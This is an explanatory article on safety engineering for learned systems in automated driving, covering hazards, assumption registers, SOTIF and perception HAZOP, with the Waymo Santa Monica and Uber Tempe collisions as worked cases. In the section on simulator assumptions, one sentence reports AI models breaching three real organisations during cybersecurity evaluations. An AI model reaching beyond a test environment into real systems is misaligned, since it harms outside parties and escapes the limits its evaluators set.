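# Reasoning about rare events and violated assumptions in the safety engineering of learned systems

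## What makes a learned system in an open environment hard to analyse

Safety engineering means finding out how a machine could hurt people, then changing the machine or its use until the remaining risk is acceptable. Its older methods were developed for machines whose parts engineers had designed individually and could list, such as valves, relays and brake lines. Cars, aircraft and robots now also contain *learned components*, whose behaviour comes from fitting a model to data rather than from rules somebody wrote. Many of these machines work in an *open environment*, such as a city street, where nobody can list all the possible objects, events and combinations beforehand. Engineers who deploy a learned system there still have to identify what could go wrong, and automated driving provides the most extensive public record of their attempts.

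### A collision without a reported fault

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo robotaxi struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The most detailed public account is *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary page from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The car had just let out a passenger at a stop sign in front of the school, turned left and driven north with nobody aboard. Five vehicles were queued in the oncoming lane. The girl got out of the right rear door of the fifth, went round to its front and crossed quickly through the gap between it and a Chevrolet Suburban, a large SUV. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph. It braked and hit her near its front right headlight, so she had already crossed most of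 its width. She fell, then walked to the kerb, and reported minor injuries.

It was a clear, dry morning. The speed limit there was 25 mph, but a 15-mph school zone had ended about 40 feet earlier, which a car at 17 mph covers in under two seconds.

The NTSB's investigation still appears to be open. On 3 March 2026 the agency wrote that all aspects remained under investigation and named no probable cause, and no final report seems to have followed. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, opened a separate inquiry on 28 January. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, a later Reuters story in The Straits Times about a different inquiry, mentions the January probe but gives no outcome. The two agencies describe the scene differently. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the notice that opened its inquiry, says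 the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, while the NTSB, working from video, describes a queue at a stop sign. The difference matters for predicting what happens next, because vehicles in a queue have people in them who may get out.

None of these accounts reports a dead sensor, a software crash or a failed brake. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) emphasises how well the car reacted. According to the company, the system detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, whereas a model of a fully attentive human driver predicts an impact at about 14 mph. These are Waymo's own figures; the NTSB page gives the 17 mph but no speed at impact. Even if they are accurate, the comparison covers only the reaction once the girl began to emerge. NHTSA is asking whether the car showed "appropriate caution"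 in the seconds before that, so close to a school at drop-off time, with other children and a crossing guard nearby.

A stopping-distance calculation shows how the two questions differ. A car at speed *v* that starts to brake after a delay *t*, with deceleration *a*, needs a distance of *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) to stop. With invented values of 0.3 seconds for the delay and 7 metres per second squared for the deceleration, the car needs about 6.4 metres to stop from 17 mph and about 2.8 metres from 10 mph. If a child appears five metres ahead, the car stops in time from 10 mph but hits her from 17 mph, even though every part is working correctly.

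### The parked row, and five terms

In a simplified version of the case, an automated vehicle passes a row of parked vehicles, and a pedestrian may step out from between them. The field's basic terms are easiest to define using this example, whatever the NTSB eventually finds about the real case.

A *hazard* is a state or behaviour of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions of the environment. Here the hazard is that the car passes a gap too fast to stop within the distance it can see is clear. The child and the collision are not themselves the hazard. The hazard may be present at every gap in the row, even though nothing happens at nearly all of them.

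An *assumption* is a statement about the world, the system or its users that a safety argument relies on without proving. For example, an argument that the car's speed past the row is safe might rely on anyone about to cross being visible on the pavement first. This assumption is plausible and usually true, and it may never have been written down.

The *operational design domain*, or ODD, is the set of conditions a system is designed to operate in, such as road types, weather and speeds. US rules require companies to report certain crashes to the regulator, and in the *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), Waymo entered "Yes" for "Within ODD". An ODD can exclude snow or motorways, but the only way to exclude a child stepping out of a queue is to exclude streets with children on them.

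A *functional insufficiency* is a limit of the specification or of performance that can cause hazardous behaviour even when nothing is broken. The specification is insufficient if, for example, it has no requirement to slow down beside gaps. Performance is insufficient if the detector does not report a person until more than a head and a shoulder are visible.

The last term, *triggering condition*, means a condition in a scenario that turns a functional insufficiency into hazardous behaviour. The condition depends on the insufficiency. For the missing requirement, it is the row of tall vehicles, because the car keeps its speed when it reaches them. For the weak detector, it is a half-hidden child, because the car brakes late when the child appears. In both cases, harm also requires a person to be in the car's path at the wrong moment. Engineers have a formal method of searching for triggering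 conditions, but using it requires knowing what a failure without a fault looks like.

### Why nothing needs to break

Automotive safety standards long concentrated on faults. The ISO 26262 series, which covers faults in vehicle electronics, aims at the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning behaviour and assumes that the function would be safe if it worked as intended. *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) covers the cases where this assumption is false. Its subject, SOTIF, is the absence of unreasonable risk caused by limits of the design rather than by faults. ISO's examples are a function that cannot perceive its surroundings correctly, an algorithm that handles variations in sensor input poorly, and a decision that people did not expect. ISO adds that these factors are particularly relevant to machine learning.

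ISO's case for the second standard is that functional insufficiencies, such as a missing requirement, need different measures from other faults, though it concedes that they could be classed as systematic faults. That seems right, because an engineer can replace a cracked hose but cannot replace a camera with one that sees through an SUV. The risk has to be reduced in another way, perhaps by lowering the car's speed or restricting where it may drive.

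An engineer specifying a braking circuit can write down the pressure that a given pedal force must produce, how quickly, and at what temperatures, and can list the ways in which each hose, valve and wire might fail. A tester can then check the finished circuit against every line. "Detect pedestrians" cannot be specified this way. Madala and Do observe in *Resolving Confusion of Unknowns in Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) that a pedestrian has attributes such as the type and colour of clothing, that analysts would have to consider how every value affects safety, and that they may overlook some elements of the environment because these occur in only a few places. Analysts also have to guess which attributes to include. If they chose ten attributes with five values each, they would already have nearly ten million kinds of pedestrian, before considering lighting or a car bonnet that hides the pedestrian's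 legs.

Developers therefore supply examples instead of a definition, such as images in which people have marked the pedestrians, and fit a model to them. The data set largely serves as the specification, so anything missing from the data is also left unspecified. Testing cannot fully make up for these gaps. ASAM's *ISO 21448 SOTIF*, a summary by an automotive standards association, contrasts such functions with a steering rod because nobody can test every scenario in which sensors and software might interact.

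It is tempting to blame machine learning for all of this. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *What's Really Different with AI?*, resist the temptation. They take up a remark by the safety researcher Philip Koopman that machine learning "breaks the Vee", the V-shaped process in which engineers refine requirements down one arm and test against them up the other. The open environment breaks it as well, they answer. A programmer who wrote every line of a pedestrian detector by hand could not foresee all the situations it would meet, and somebody would still have to decide how slowly a car should pass a parked row. (If the answer is walking pace at every gap, the car will be useless on most residential streets.)

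Learning adds further difficulties. Nolte and colleagues point to models with up to trillions of interacting parameters, whose inner workings no engineer can follow, and to outputs that can change sharply after a slight change of input. It is useful to distinguish these difficulties from those of the open environment because solving one does not solve the other. For example, a better-trained detector does not make up for a missing rule about speed. Work on the model can reduce the difficulties that come from the model, but on their view the uncertainty of the open world never disappears, so some *residual risk*, the risk left after all planned measures, always remains for somebody to judge.

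### Four areas of scenarios

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether the analysts know of them and whether they are hazardous. The numbering below follows Madala and Do, and the entries apply it to the parked row.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Known** | Area 1: the car passes the row at a speed from which it can stop at any gap | Area 2: testers have found that the car brakes late for a child who is mostly hidden behind a bonnet |
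| **Unknown** | Area 4: a sight that nobody considered and that the car handles well | Area 3: a sight that nobody considered and at which the car drives on |

The aim is to enlarge area 1 and shrink areas 2 and 3. Discovering a scenario in area 3 only moves it to area 2. Moving it to area 1 requires changing the system or restricting it so that it doesn't encounter the scenario. A software update can also move scenarios into area 3, because it may fix one late reaction but introduce another that nobody has seen yet.

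Area 3 is hard to analyse because nobody can inspect it, and the number of scenarios in it is a poor measure of its danger, which depends on how often they occur and how bad they are. Madala and Do accept that finding all the unknowns is impossible. On their reading of the standards, developers should show that unknowns seldom occur and that the organisation has a way of learning from those that do. ASAM describes the aim similarly, as safe behaviour in known scenarios and a sufficiently low likelihood of meeting unknown unsafe ones. It is hard to show that this likelihood is low enough if the danger lies in a *heavy tail*, that is, in very many kinds of event that are each rare, because each discovery then removes only a small part of the total danger.

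The Santa Monica collision does not obviously belong in area 3, because the scenario was known in outline. Driving instructors have long warned about children between parked cars. No public document establishes whether the people who built this system knew the details of the scenario.

### Three kinds of surprise

People in the field often speak of "edge cases", a phrase that runs together situations needing quite different work.

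Engineers have already thought of some very rare events, such as a child running out at the one moment when the car is too close to stop. They still need to know how often such an event happens, and they can estimate this, at least in principle, by driving or simulating enough passes.

Other surprises consist entirely of familiar things. In Santa Monica these included a queue at a stop sign, a tall SUV, the end of a slow zone a few car lengths back, the drop-off hour and a child leaving a car by the door away from the traffic. An analyst who considered each item separately might find no problem with any of them, but together they leave a person hidden until she is almost in the lane. The number of combinations grows far faster than the number of items.

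Other events violate an assumption in the safety argument. Suppose the argument for the parked row assumes that people about to cross are first visible on the pavement. A child who climbs out of a car in the row and crosses from there violates that assumption. (Nothing public suggests that Waymo relied on it.) More test driving is weak protection against such events, because if the engineers drive only on streets where the assumption holds, they learn little about streets where it fails, however many miles they gather. They have to write the assumption down, and something has to check it while the car drives.

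Whether an event counts as a rare case or a violated assumption depends on what the analysts had in mind beforehand, so two teams can classify the same event differently.

### Unknown to the analyst, the vehicle or the model

In the four areas, "unknown" usually means unknown to the people doing the analysis. Madala and Do argue that this is too narrow, and also apply the term to the vehicle and to each model inside it. As shorthand, an input is called unknown to a model if the model cannot identify it correctly, and a situation is called unknown to a vehicle if the vehicle as a whole is unfamiliar with it or misinterprets it.

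Their example of an unknown known for the model is a detector that finds a pedestrian in one camera frame and misses her in the next. The model has what it needs to identify her but fails to do so in the second frame. If the training data contained nobody in her type of clothing, she would be an unknown unknown, and the remedy would be new data.

The vehicle can fail to respond to an object that one of its sensors has detected. Suppose the lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, detects a pedestrian whom the cameras miss. If the software gives the cameras priority, the planner discards the lidar's detection and the car drives on. Retraining the camera model might help, but changing the rule that combines the sensors' outputs is a more direct fix.

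An analyst may know that a type of failure occurs without knowing its cause. For example, engineers may know that detectors sometimes miss pedestrians but have no idea why a particular detector missed a particular pedestrian until someone finds the frame and studies it.

A gap in the engineers' knowledge or in one model's abilities may also be harmless. A model may give the right output for something its engineers never thought of, and a traffic-sign model that cannot recognise pedestrians is no danger if another model in the car can. A list of what the engineers have not considered is therefore a poor guide to what the car will get wrong, and the analysis has to examine the engineers' knowledge, the vehicle's architecture and the model's behaviour separately.

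### The tasks in order

The work runs roughly in the following order, though findings at any step can send engineers back to an earlier one.

1. Record the assumptions and ask what follows if each fails. This produces a register of assumptions with their consequences.
2. Search the learned perception for hazards: a list of functional insufficiencies and their triggering conditions.
3. Examine planning and the people who support the vehicle: a list of commands, or missing commands, that would be unsafe, and of the constraints that rule them out.
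4. Analyse rare combinations: the combinations that deserve tests, and the single conditions that could defeat several safeguards together.
5. Search for failures in simulation: concrete cases in which the system violates a safety requirement.
6. Estimate how probable a rare failure is: a rate, with its uncertainty.
7. Estimate how much danger testing has not revealed: an estimate or an upper limit for what remains unseen.
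8. Watch the assumptions in operation: warnings that one has failed, and a safe response to each warning.
9. Learn from incidents: corrections, and evidence on whether they worked.
10. Judge the whole safety argument: a decision to deploy, restrict or stop, with the remaining doubts on record.

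## Recording assumptions and asking what follows if each one fails

The analysis starts with a written record of the assumptions, such as that people about to cross are first visible on the pavement. The record has to be detailed enough for someone to tell when an assumption has failed and know what to do next.

### Where to look

Some assumptions are easy to find because a calculation requires them. An analyst estimating a risk has to enter the number of people exposed to it, and that number is an explicit assumption. *Assumptions in quantitative risk assessments* (Flage and Askeland, 2020) contrasts such entries with tacit assumptions, such as a belief about how the system works behind an expert's probability judgement. Taking each line of a document and asking what else has to be true for that line to keep people safe is a better way to find tacit assumptions than searching for the word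 "assume", which will not turn them up.

Analysts can start by looking for assumptions in the requirements. A requirement to detect pedestrians at 30 metres depends on their being visible at that distance, so it does not protect a child hidden by a van until the car is five metres away. Analysts should also check what the ODD omits. If it lists rain and snow but not darkness, whoever wrote it has assumed that the system copes at night. If annotators could label objects in the training data only as vehicle, pedestrian, cyclist or "other", the developers have assumed that those four categories are enough. A staffing plan with one remote helper for every twenty cars (an invented ratio) relies on those cars seldom needing help at the same time.

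A simulator contains assumptions about how people move. For example, every simulated child may walk at an adult's pace. Engineers can also be wrong about the test environment itself. In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). The people running the evaluations had wrongly assumed that the test environment was not connected to real systems.

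### A register for the parked row

The team then enters each assumption in a register. The six rows below are invented and do not describe any company's system.

| Assumption and origin | Reason | Owner | How it could fail | Consequence | Sign of failure | Response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People about to cross are first visible on the pavement (requirements) | Nearly all crossings in recorded drives began there | Planning lead | Somebody gets out of a vehicle in the row | The car is too fast to stop at the gap | People whom the sensors first detect in the road, close to the car | Slow down beside vehicles that may have people in them |
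| The mapped school zone covers the street where children cross (ODD) | The city chose the limits of the zone | Mapping lead | Children cross just past the end of the zone | The car speeds up among children | Frequent detections of children outside mapped zones | Keep the lower speed for another block at school hours |
| The detector has learned from enough half-hidden people (training data) | The data set contains thousands of them | Data lead | Annotators skipped people who were mostly out of sight | The car brakes late | Lidar detections that come several frames before the camera's | Slow down at gaps until a retrained detector passes its tests |
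| Simulated pedestrians move like real ones (simulator) | Developers fitted their speeds to recordings of adults | Simulation lead | Children run | The car passes tests that it should fail | Recorded crossings faster than any in the simulator | Refit the speeds and repeat the tests |
| Remote staff answer a stopped car within ten seconds (staffing plan) | That was last quarter's average | Operations lead | Many cars call at once | The car blocks the lane and people walk round it into traffic | Longer waits for an answer | Take cars out of service |
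| The tyres grip well enough to brake at 7 m/s² (requirements) | Test-track results on dry asphalt | Braking lead | Rain, leaves or ice | The car needs more distance to stop | Wheel slip during ordinary braking | Lower the speed |

Writing down the reason for an assumption often exposes a weak one. For example, recordings of adults are no evidence about children, and the operations lead can learn very little about the worst hour of the year from an average of ten seconds. The owner should have the authority to carry out the response, and may not be the engineer who made the assumption.

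The sign of failure is usually the hardest entry to fill in, because it has to appear before anyone gets hurt. Cases where a person is first seen already in the road are a good sign, since a fleet will record many harmless ones before a collision. The monitors described in a later section can detect some signs while the car drives. A list with a separate row for each assumption doesn't show that one rainstorm could invalidate several assumptions together, so the analysis of rare combinations has to cover this.

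### Choosing the assumptions that need work

A register for a real vehicle could list hundreds of assumptions, most of which will never cause trouble. Assumption-based planning is a way to find the ones that might. James Dewar's book on the method grew out of military planning, and RAND's summary of the book (2002) traces many unwelcome surprises to assumptions that an organisation's leaders had "forgotten" they were making.

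In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar starts from a finished plan and lists its assumptions. The planners then mark which are *load-bearing* (the plan's success depends heavily on them) and which are *vulnerable* (future events could overturn them). Assumptions that are both deserve most of the attention. In the parked-row example, the assumption that people will appear first on the pavement is both, while the assumption that the brakes' hydraulic fluid is incompressible is load-bearing but hardly vulnerable.

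For each such assumption, the planners define *signposts*, which are events or thresholds that show the assumption is broken or dangerously weak and somebody must act. They also look for *shaping actions*, which make the assumption more likely to hold, and *hedging actions*, which prepare for its failure. Dewar gives the example of driving an unreliable car to a restaurant. Taking the car to the garage is shaping, and arranging to borrow the neighbour's is hedging. At the parked row, asking the school to move its drop-off point would be shaping, and passing the gaps at 10 mph would be hedging. Hedging is generally more valuable for safety work, because shaping alone leaves people unprotected if the assumption still fails.

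Dewar also recommends showing the list to outsiders with the caveat "These are all the load-bearing assumptions we could think of". Readers then tend to add any missing assumptions that seem obvious to them. A crossing guard, for example, might quickly notice what the register above leaves out. He also warns that a new plan brings new assumptions. If the car slows to 10 mph at every gap, the engineers have to assume that impatient drivers behind it will not overtake and hit the child themselves.

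The evidence that the method works is thin. Dewar admits that nobody can easily count the surprises it has prevented, and he relies on cases from his own practice, such as a manufacturer whose plans in late 2000 assumed the economy would keep growing. The ranking also depends on the judgement of the people doing it. His book opens with US officers in 1940 who hear a colleague suggest a Japanese air attack on a naval base in Hawaii and dismiss the idea without considering it, so a complete list of possible events would not have helped them.

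### How far an assumption can bend

Many assumptions fail by degree. Terje Aven, a risk researcher, introduced the idea of *assumption deviation risk* in 2013 for these cases. The analyst considers how large a deviation from the assumption might be, how likely it is and what effect it would have, and then judges the strength of the knowledge behind those answers. Khorsandi and Aven (2017), in *Incorporating assumption deviation risk in quantitative risk assessments*, instead start with the safety objectives of an offshore installation, ask what deviation would violate them, and then consider how uncertain it is that such a deviation will occur.

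In *An extended method for evaluating assumptions deviations in quantitative risk assessment*, Bani-Mustafa, Flage and colleagues turn this into a scoring procedure and apply it to flooding at a nuclear power plant. They define deviation as *D* = (*p*ₜ − *p*)/*p*, where *p* is the value the analysis assumes and *p*ₜ is the value experts believe to be true. They count deviations towards danger as positive. The *margin of deviation* is the largest deviation that leaves the decision unchanged.

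Both quantities can be calculated for the parked row. Suppose the argument assumes that a person becomes visible at least 8 metres ahead (an invented figure). With the braking values used earlier, the car needs 6.4 metres to stop from 17 mph, so it can still stop in time if the true distance is up to 20% shorter than assumed. If engineers who have measured the gaps think 5 metres is realistic, the deviation is 37.5%, nearly twice that margin. From 10 mph the car needs only 2.8 metres, so the margin is 65%.

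Likelihood is harder to rate. Bani-Mustafa and colleagues sort it into three levels, with boundaries at 20% and 30%, according to how strongly experts believe that reality differs from the assumption. Suppose a child steps out at 5 metres in one pass out of 100,000, and a fleet makes a million such passes a month (both figures are invented). An expert thinking of a single pass could call the deviation extremely unlikely, while another thinking of the ten children a month could call it certain. The register therefore has to include whether the likelihood is for one pass or for a month of fleet operation.

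The score for strength of knowledge distinguishes a team that measured 400 gaps from a team that guessed, even if both arrived at 5 metres. It combines ratings for the realism of the assumptions, the understanding of the phenomenon, the data, the agreement among peers and the competence of the experts. An assumption counts as very critical if the knowledge behind it is weak and its failure could push the risk past the safety limit.

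Cautious assumptions need this scrutiny too, at least when the analysis compares options. If engineers assume the worst about a slower car but make realistic assumptions about a car with an extra sensor, they may choose the more dangerous design because its estimated risk is lower.

The procedure covers only assumptions that change a number in the risk model. Bani-Mustafa and colleagues explicitly leave out assumptions about the model's structure, which is a serious gap for learned systems. If the planning software does not represent somebody climbing out of a parked car, for example, there is no parameter for that behaviour whose value could deviate from the assumed one.

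### Measuring a margin by experiment

Engineers can calculate the margin for a stopping distance with a formula, but no formula exists for how much camera noise a learned planner tolerates before it drives badly, so they have to measure it. Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) measured it in *When and How Severely* for Alpamayo R1, a ten-billion-parameter driving model that takes in camera images and produces a path and a written reason for it.

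The test used 1,996 recorded clips of real driving, each altered in eight ways: random noise at four strengths (σ = 10, 30, 50 and 70), two densities of artificial fog, a darker picture and a brighter one. For each of the 15,968 cases, the error was the average distance between the model's path and the clip's reference path. A noise level counted as safe if the error was less than 15% above its value on clean images.

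The highest safe level was 50 for all clips together, but it differed when the scenarios were taken separately. The last column covers only the cases in which an alteration changed the model's written reason. It shows the share of those cases whose paths fell in the top two of six bands for distance from the path on clean images.

| Scenario | Clips | Highest safe σ | 95% interval | Share in the top two bands |
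| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nudging to the right, as around a parked vehicle | 7 | 30 | 30–70 | 13.6% |
| Lane keeping | 213 | 50 | 10–70 | 2.9% |
| Following a vehicle | 475 | 50 | 30–70 | 3.0% |
| Passing | 177 | 70 | 30–70 | 3.3% |
| Turning right | 40 | 70 | 50–70 | 6.8% |
| Stop signal | 302 | 70 | 50–70 | 11.8% |
| Intersection | 344 | 70 | 50–70 | 8.8% |

At stop signals, the model tolerated the strongest noise in the experiment, but when its reasoning changed, large deviations were about four times as common as in lane keeping. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest that a traffic light remains visible through heavy noise, but that mistaking "stop" for "go" changes the whole path. They conclude that an ODD should specify a noise threshold and a severity figure for every scenario.

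That recommendation seems sound, but the thresholds are uncertain, and their intervals overlap heavily. When the researchers resampled the clips, the stop-signal threshold came out at 70 in only 56% of the resamples. The pooled result is also sensitive to small differences. On the clips with a scenario label, the error at σ = 70 was 2.214 metres against a permitted 2.209, so whether the threshold is 50 or 70 depends on a difference of five millimetres. The scenario most like the parked row has only seven clips, and its 13.6% is three cases out of 22.

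The study also measured path error rather than harm. In the nudging clips the clean error was 1.94 metres, so the 15% allowance comes to about 29 centimetres. That could be the whole gap between the car and a parked van's mirror, but it would hardly matter in an empty lane. Priyadershi and Frtunikj call the 15% reasonable but arbitrary. They tested one model on one data set, and both work for NVIDIA, which published the data. To find the margin before a collision, an engineer would have to replace the percentage with the clearance available in each scene.

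### What a contract leaves open

When different teams build the parts of a system, they can write their assumptions into the interfaces. An *assume-guarantee contract* pairs an assumption *A* about a component's surroundings with a guarantee *G* about its behaviour. The component satisfies the contract if *G* holds whenever *A* holds.

Suppose the planner's contract assumes that perception reports every person while they are still at least 6.4 metres ahead, and guarantees that the car will then stop in time from 17 mph. The perception contract guarantees a report as soon as half of a person's body is visible. The two contracts fit together only if the perception guarantee implies the planner's assumption. It doesn't, because it doesn't specify how far away a person will be when half visible. The missing statement is about the street and no component can guarantee it, so it belongs in the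 register. Finding such gaps is one of the better reasons to write contracts.

The contract has the form "if *A*, then *G*", which is true whenever *A* is false. If a child appears at 5 metres, *A* is false, so the planner satisfies the contract whether it brakes hard or keeps its speed. A proof that the planner meets its contract would remain valid even if the car hit the child.

Engineers can add a second contract with a weaker assumption and a weaker guarantee. The planner might guarantee full braking within 0.3 seconds for a person at any distance, but not that the car will stop in time. With the same braking values, the car would hit the child at about 10 mph instead of 17. Uber's test cars lacked such a guarantee in 2018.

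### Three assumptions in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat at the wheel to supervise the system. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system reported no sensor failure. It detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, about 350 feet away, but never classified her as a pedestrian.

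| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Stationary after each change, otherwise along the neighbouring lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
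| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a goal typical of its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle. It gave no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, so its design assumed that people cross at crosswalks. It could still predict a crossing elsewhere from a person's movement, but only while it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian. This relied on a second assumption, that an object's class stays stable. The software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it reclassified the object, so it repeatedly treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a new, stationary object.

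People at Uber knew that the assumption about crosswalks was false. The company trained its operators with dummies that imitated jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they met real ones, routinely according to one passage of the NTSB report and occasionally according to another. The fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times. If a register had named someone responsible for the assumption, the engineers who wrote the path prediction might have learned that it was false, though they might still not have acted on it.

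The third assumption was that an attentive operator would take over in time when the system could not avoid a crash. When the system recognised the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it suppressed braking for one second, a rule that Uber had introduced because of false alarms. After that second, the car would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gradually. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond, but this operator was streaming a video, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

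The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. The assumption had been weak from the start. The agency cites research showing that people monitor automation badly and miss more of its failures when it seldom fails, so better software would have made the assumption less safe. Uber also had its own evidence, having caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. In Dewar's terms, these violations were a signpost. During the same period Uber reduced the crew of each car from two operators to one, which removed a hedge.

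After the crash, Uber changed the software to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere, to keep an object's history when its classification changed, and to brake hard even if this would only soften an impact. Uber also put a second operator back in the car and installed a camera that detects when the driver looks away. In Uber's own simulation, the revised software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the crash.

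### Slowing for a flooded road

Waymo's recall of May 2026 followed an incident in which the car's perception had worked. On 20 April, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit in San Antonio, Texas. Waymo states in its recall filing (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026) that the car detected water that might be impassable and continued at reduced speed. The San Francisco news site SFist reports that the water swept the car into a creek.

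When Waymo recalled 3,791 driving systems, it left the cause field of the filing blank, so we can only infer what its engineers had assumed. In its letter acknowledging the recall, NHTSA (2026) describes software that may let the vehicle slow and then drive into standing water. The engineers probably assumed that slowing was enough, either because most water on roads is shallow or because the car would see the water better as it got closer. This assumption has some merit, since most puddles are harmless and a car that stops on a fast road may be hit from behind. SFist guesses that Waymo was over-correcting for earlier cars that had stopped in traffic at small puddles.

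In a register, the assumption that "slowing is enough" would have had an excellent sign that it had failed, which is the detection of water that might be impassable. The car detected such water in time but lacked the right response.

Waymo restricted its operations the same day, using weather-related controls and map changes to exclude times and places with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads while it worked on a final remedy. Narrowing the ODD is a natural hedge because it needs no new model. After its cars had driven into closed freeway construction zones at least 13 times, the company also kept them off freeways until a fix was ready, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026). In *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, Rivers (2026) describes a still later recall of all 4,488 of the company's driverless vehicles, which also involved closed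 freeway lanes.

A restriction of this kind itself assumes that the company can tell in advance which roads will flood. In May two Waymo cars stopped in floodwater in Atlanta after a rainstorm, and the company suspended its service in Dallas and five other cities, according to Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety*. Perhaps the speed limits on the Atlanta streets were too low for the restriction to apply, or the weather controls missed the storm. The restriction also needed a row in the register, with an owner and a sign of failure that did not rely on someone's video of a stranded car.

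## Finding hazards in learned perception with guide words and triggering conditions

Somebody has to notice an assumption before it can go in a register. This is hard for perception, because a requirement to detect pedestrians doesn't list glare, mirrors or mud on a lens. A *hazard and operability study*, or HAZOP, helps people think of such things. The chemical industry developed the method in the early 1970s to examine its plants.

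A HAZOP team divides a system into parts, lists the parameters of each part, and combines every parameter with a fixed set of *guide words* such as "no", "more", "reverse" and "other than". If the part is a valve and the parameter is flow, the combinations include no flow, more flow and reverse flow. For each combination, the team discusses what it would mean in the plant, what it could lead to and what to do about it. The guide words make the team discuss reverse flow even if no member has seen it.

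The method needs some adaptation for a learned detector. *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018) notes that the HAZOP standard has no guide words for the tasks of an automated vehicle. More fundamentally, HAZOP assumes that problems arise only from deviations from the design intent, as *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) explains. For example, the guide word "more" can describe flow above the level a valve was designed for, but it is unclear what "more" would deviate from when applied to the brightness of a pedestrian's coat, which has no design value.

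### Guide words for a camera

*CV-HAZOP* (Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues, 2015) largely avoids this difficulty by applying the guide words to the scene and the camera as well as to the software. It treats computer vision as a flow of information. Light leaves a source, passes through a medium such as air, strikes objects and enters a camera, called the observer. The camera turns the light into data, and an algorithm extracts the relevant information. Information can be lost at every step, and the team looked for the circumstances that cause a loss.

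They split this chain into seven locations: light sources, the medium, single objects, several objects together, the camera's optics, its electronics, and the algorithm. Each location has its own parameters. The medium, for example, has transparency, spectrum, texture, wave properties and particles. They added ten guide words to the standard seven, five about space, such as "where else", and five about time, such as "faster". The 52 parameters and 17 guide words gave them 884 combinations to work through. At least three of the four authors covered each location separately and then compared results. The exercise took a year.

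The entries below are simplified from their list and a later version of it.

| Location and parameter | Guide word | Meaning | Possible result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Light source, intensity | More | The light is stronger than expected | Lit objects are overexposed |
| Medium, transparency | Less | The air is thicker than expected | Fog or haze hides distant objects |
| Several objects, positions | Spatial periodic | Similar objects stand in a regular pattern | The algorithm confuses one with another |
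| Several objects, reflectance | Close | A reflecting object is nearer than expected | The algorithm takes a mirrored scene for a real one |
| Camera electronics, exposure | Less | The exposure is too short | Dark details disappear |

The team ended up with 947 entries, which they call "visual hazards". There are more entries than combinations because some combinations had several meanings, though others had none. In SOTIF terms, most of the entries are candidates for triggering conditions.

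### What the list showed about test data

Zendel and his co-authors then used the list to examine existing test data sets for stereo vision, in which an algorithm estimates distances by comparing images from two cameras. Six experts judged 289 of the 947 entries relevant to the task and looked for at least one example of each in three popular data sets. They found 34 in the 2006 edition of Middlebury, which shows indoor scenes, and 57 in the 2014 edition. KITTI, which shows road scenes, had 76, or about a quarter of the relevant entries. All three contained few of the effects caused by multiple light sources, the medium or the sensor.

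A missing entry matters only if the listed situations are difficult. To check this, Zendel and colleagues marked the part of each image that showed a hazard and ran six stereo algorithms. In all 18 pairings of algorithm and data set, the error rate was between 5% and 123% higher in the marked areas than across whole images. Boxes of the same size at random positions gave roughly the same errors as whole images, so the increase did not come from looking at small patches. The KITTI figures are less reliable than the others because the data set has reference distances for fewer than half of its pixels.

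This is good evidence that the experts could recognise difficult scenes, but it provides little information about difficult scenes they failed to list. The algorithms were also mostly designed by hand, whereas a detector that has learned its features from data may fail on images that look easy to a person.

Zendel, Honauer and colleagues (2017) repeated the exercise with a shorter list in *Analyzing Computer Vision Data*. Analysts had read the same general entry in considerably different ways, so the team rewrote the relevant entries as exact descriptions of what a test image must show and merged duplicates, which left 117 entries. They found usable examples of 48 across five groups of data sets. Another 50 did not appear in any of the data sets, and the rest seem to have been disputed or unusable.

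Larger data sets were hardly better. The Middlebury collections had 63 image pairs with reference distances and covered 14 entries, while Sintel, taken from an animated film, had 1,064 and covered 16. The paper suggests 32 of the missing tests for future data sets. Some are exotic, such as a camera between two parallel mirrors, but others involve conditions any car could meet, including dried mud on one lens, a cloud of small leaves and a slightly out-of-focus sensor.

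### Five guide words at the parked row

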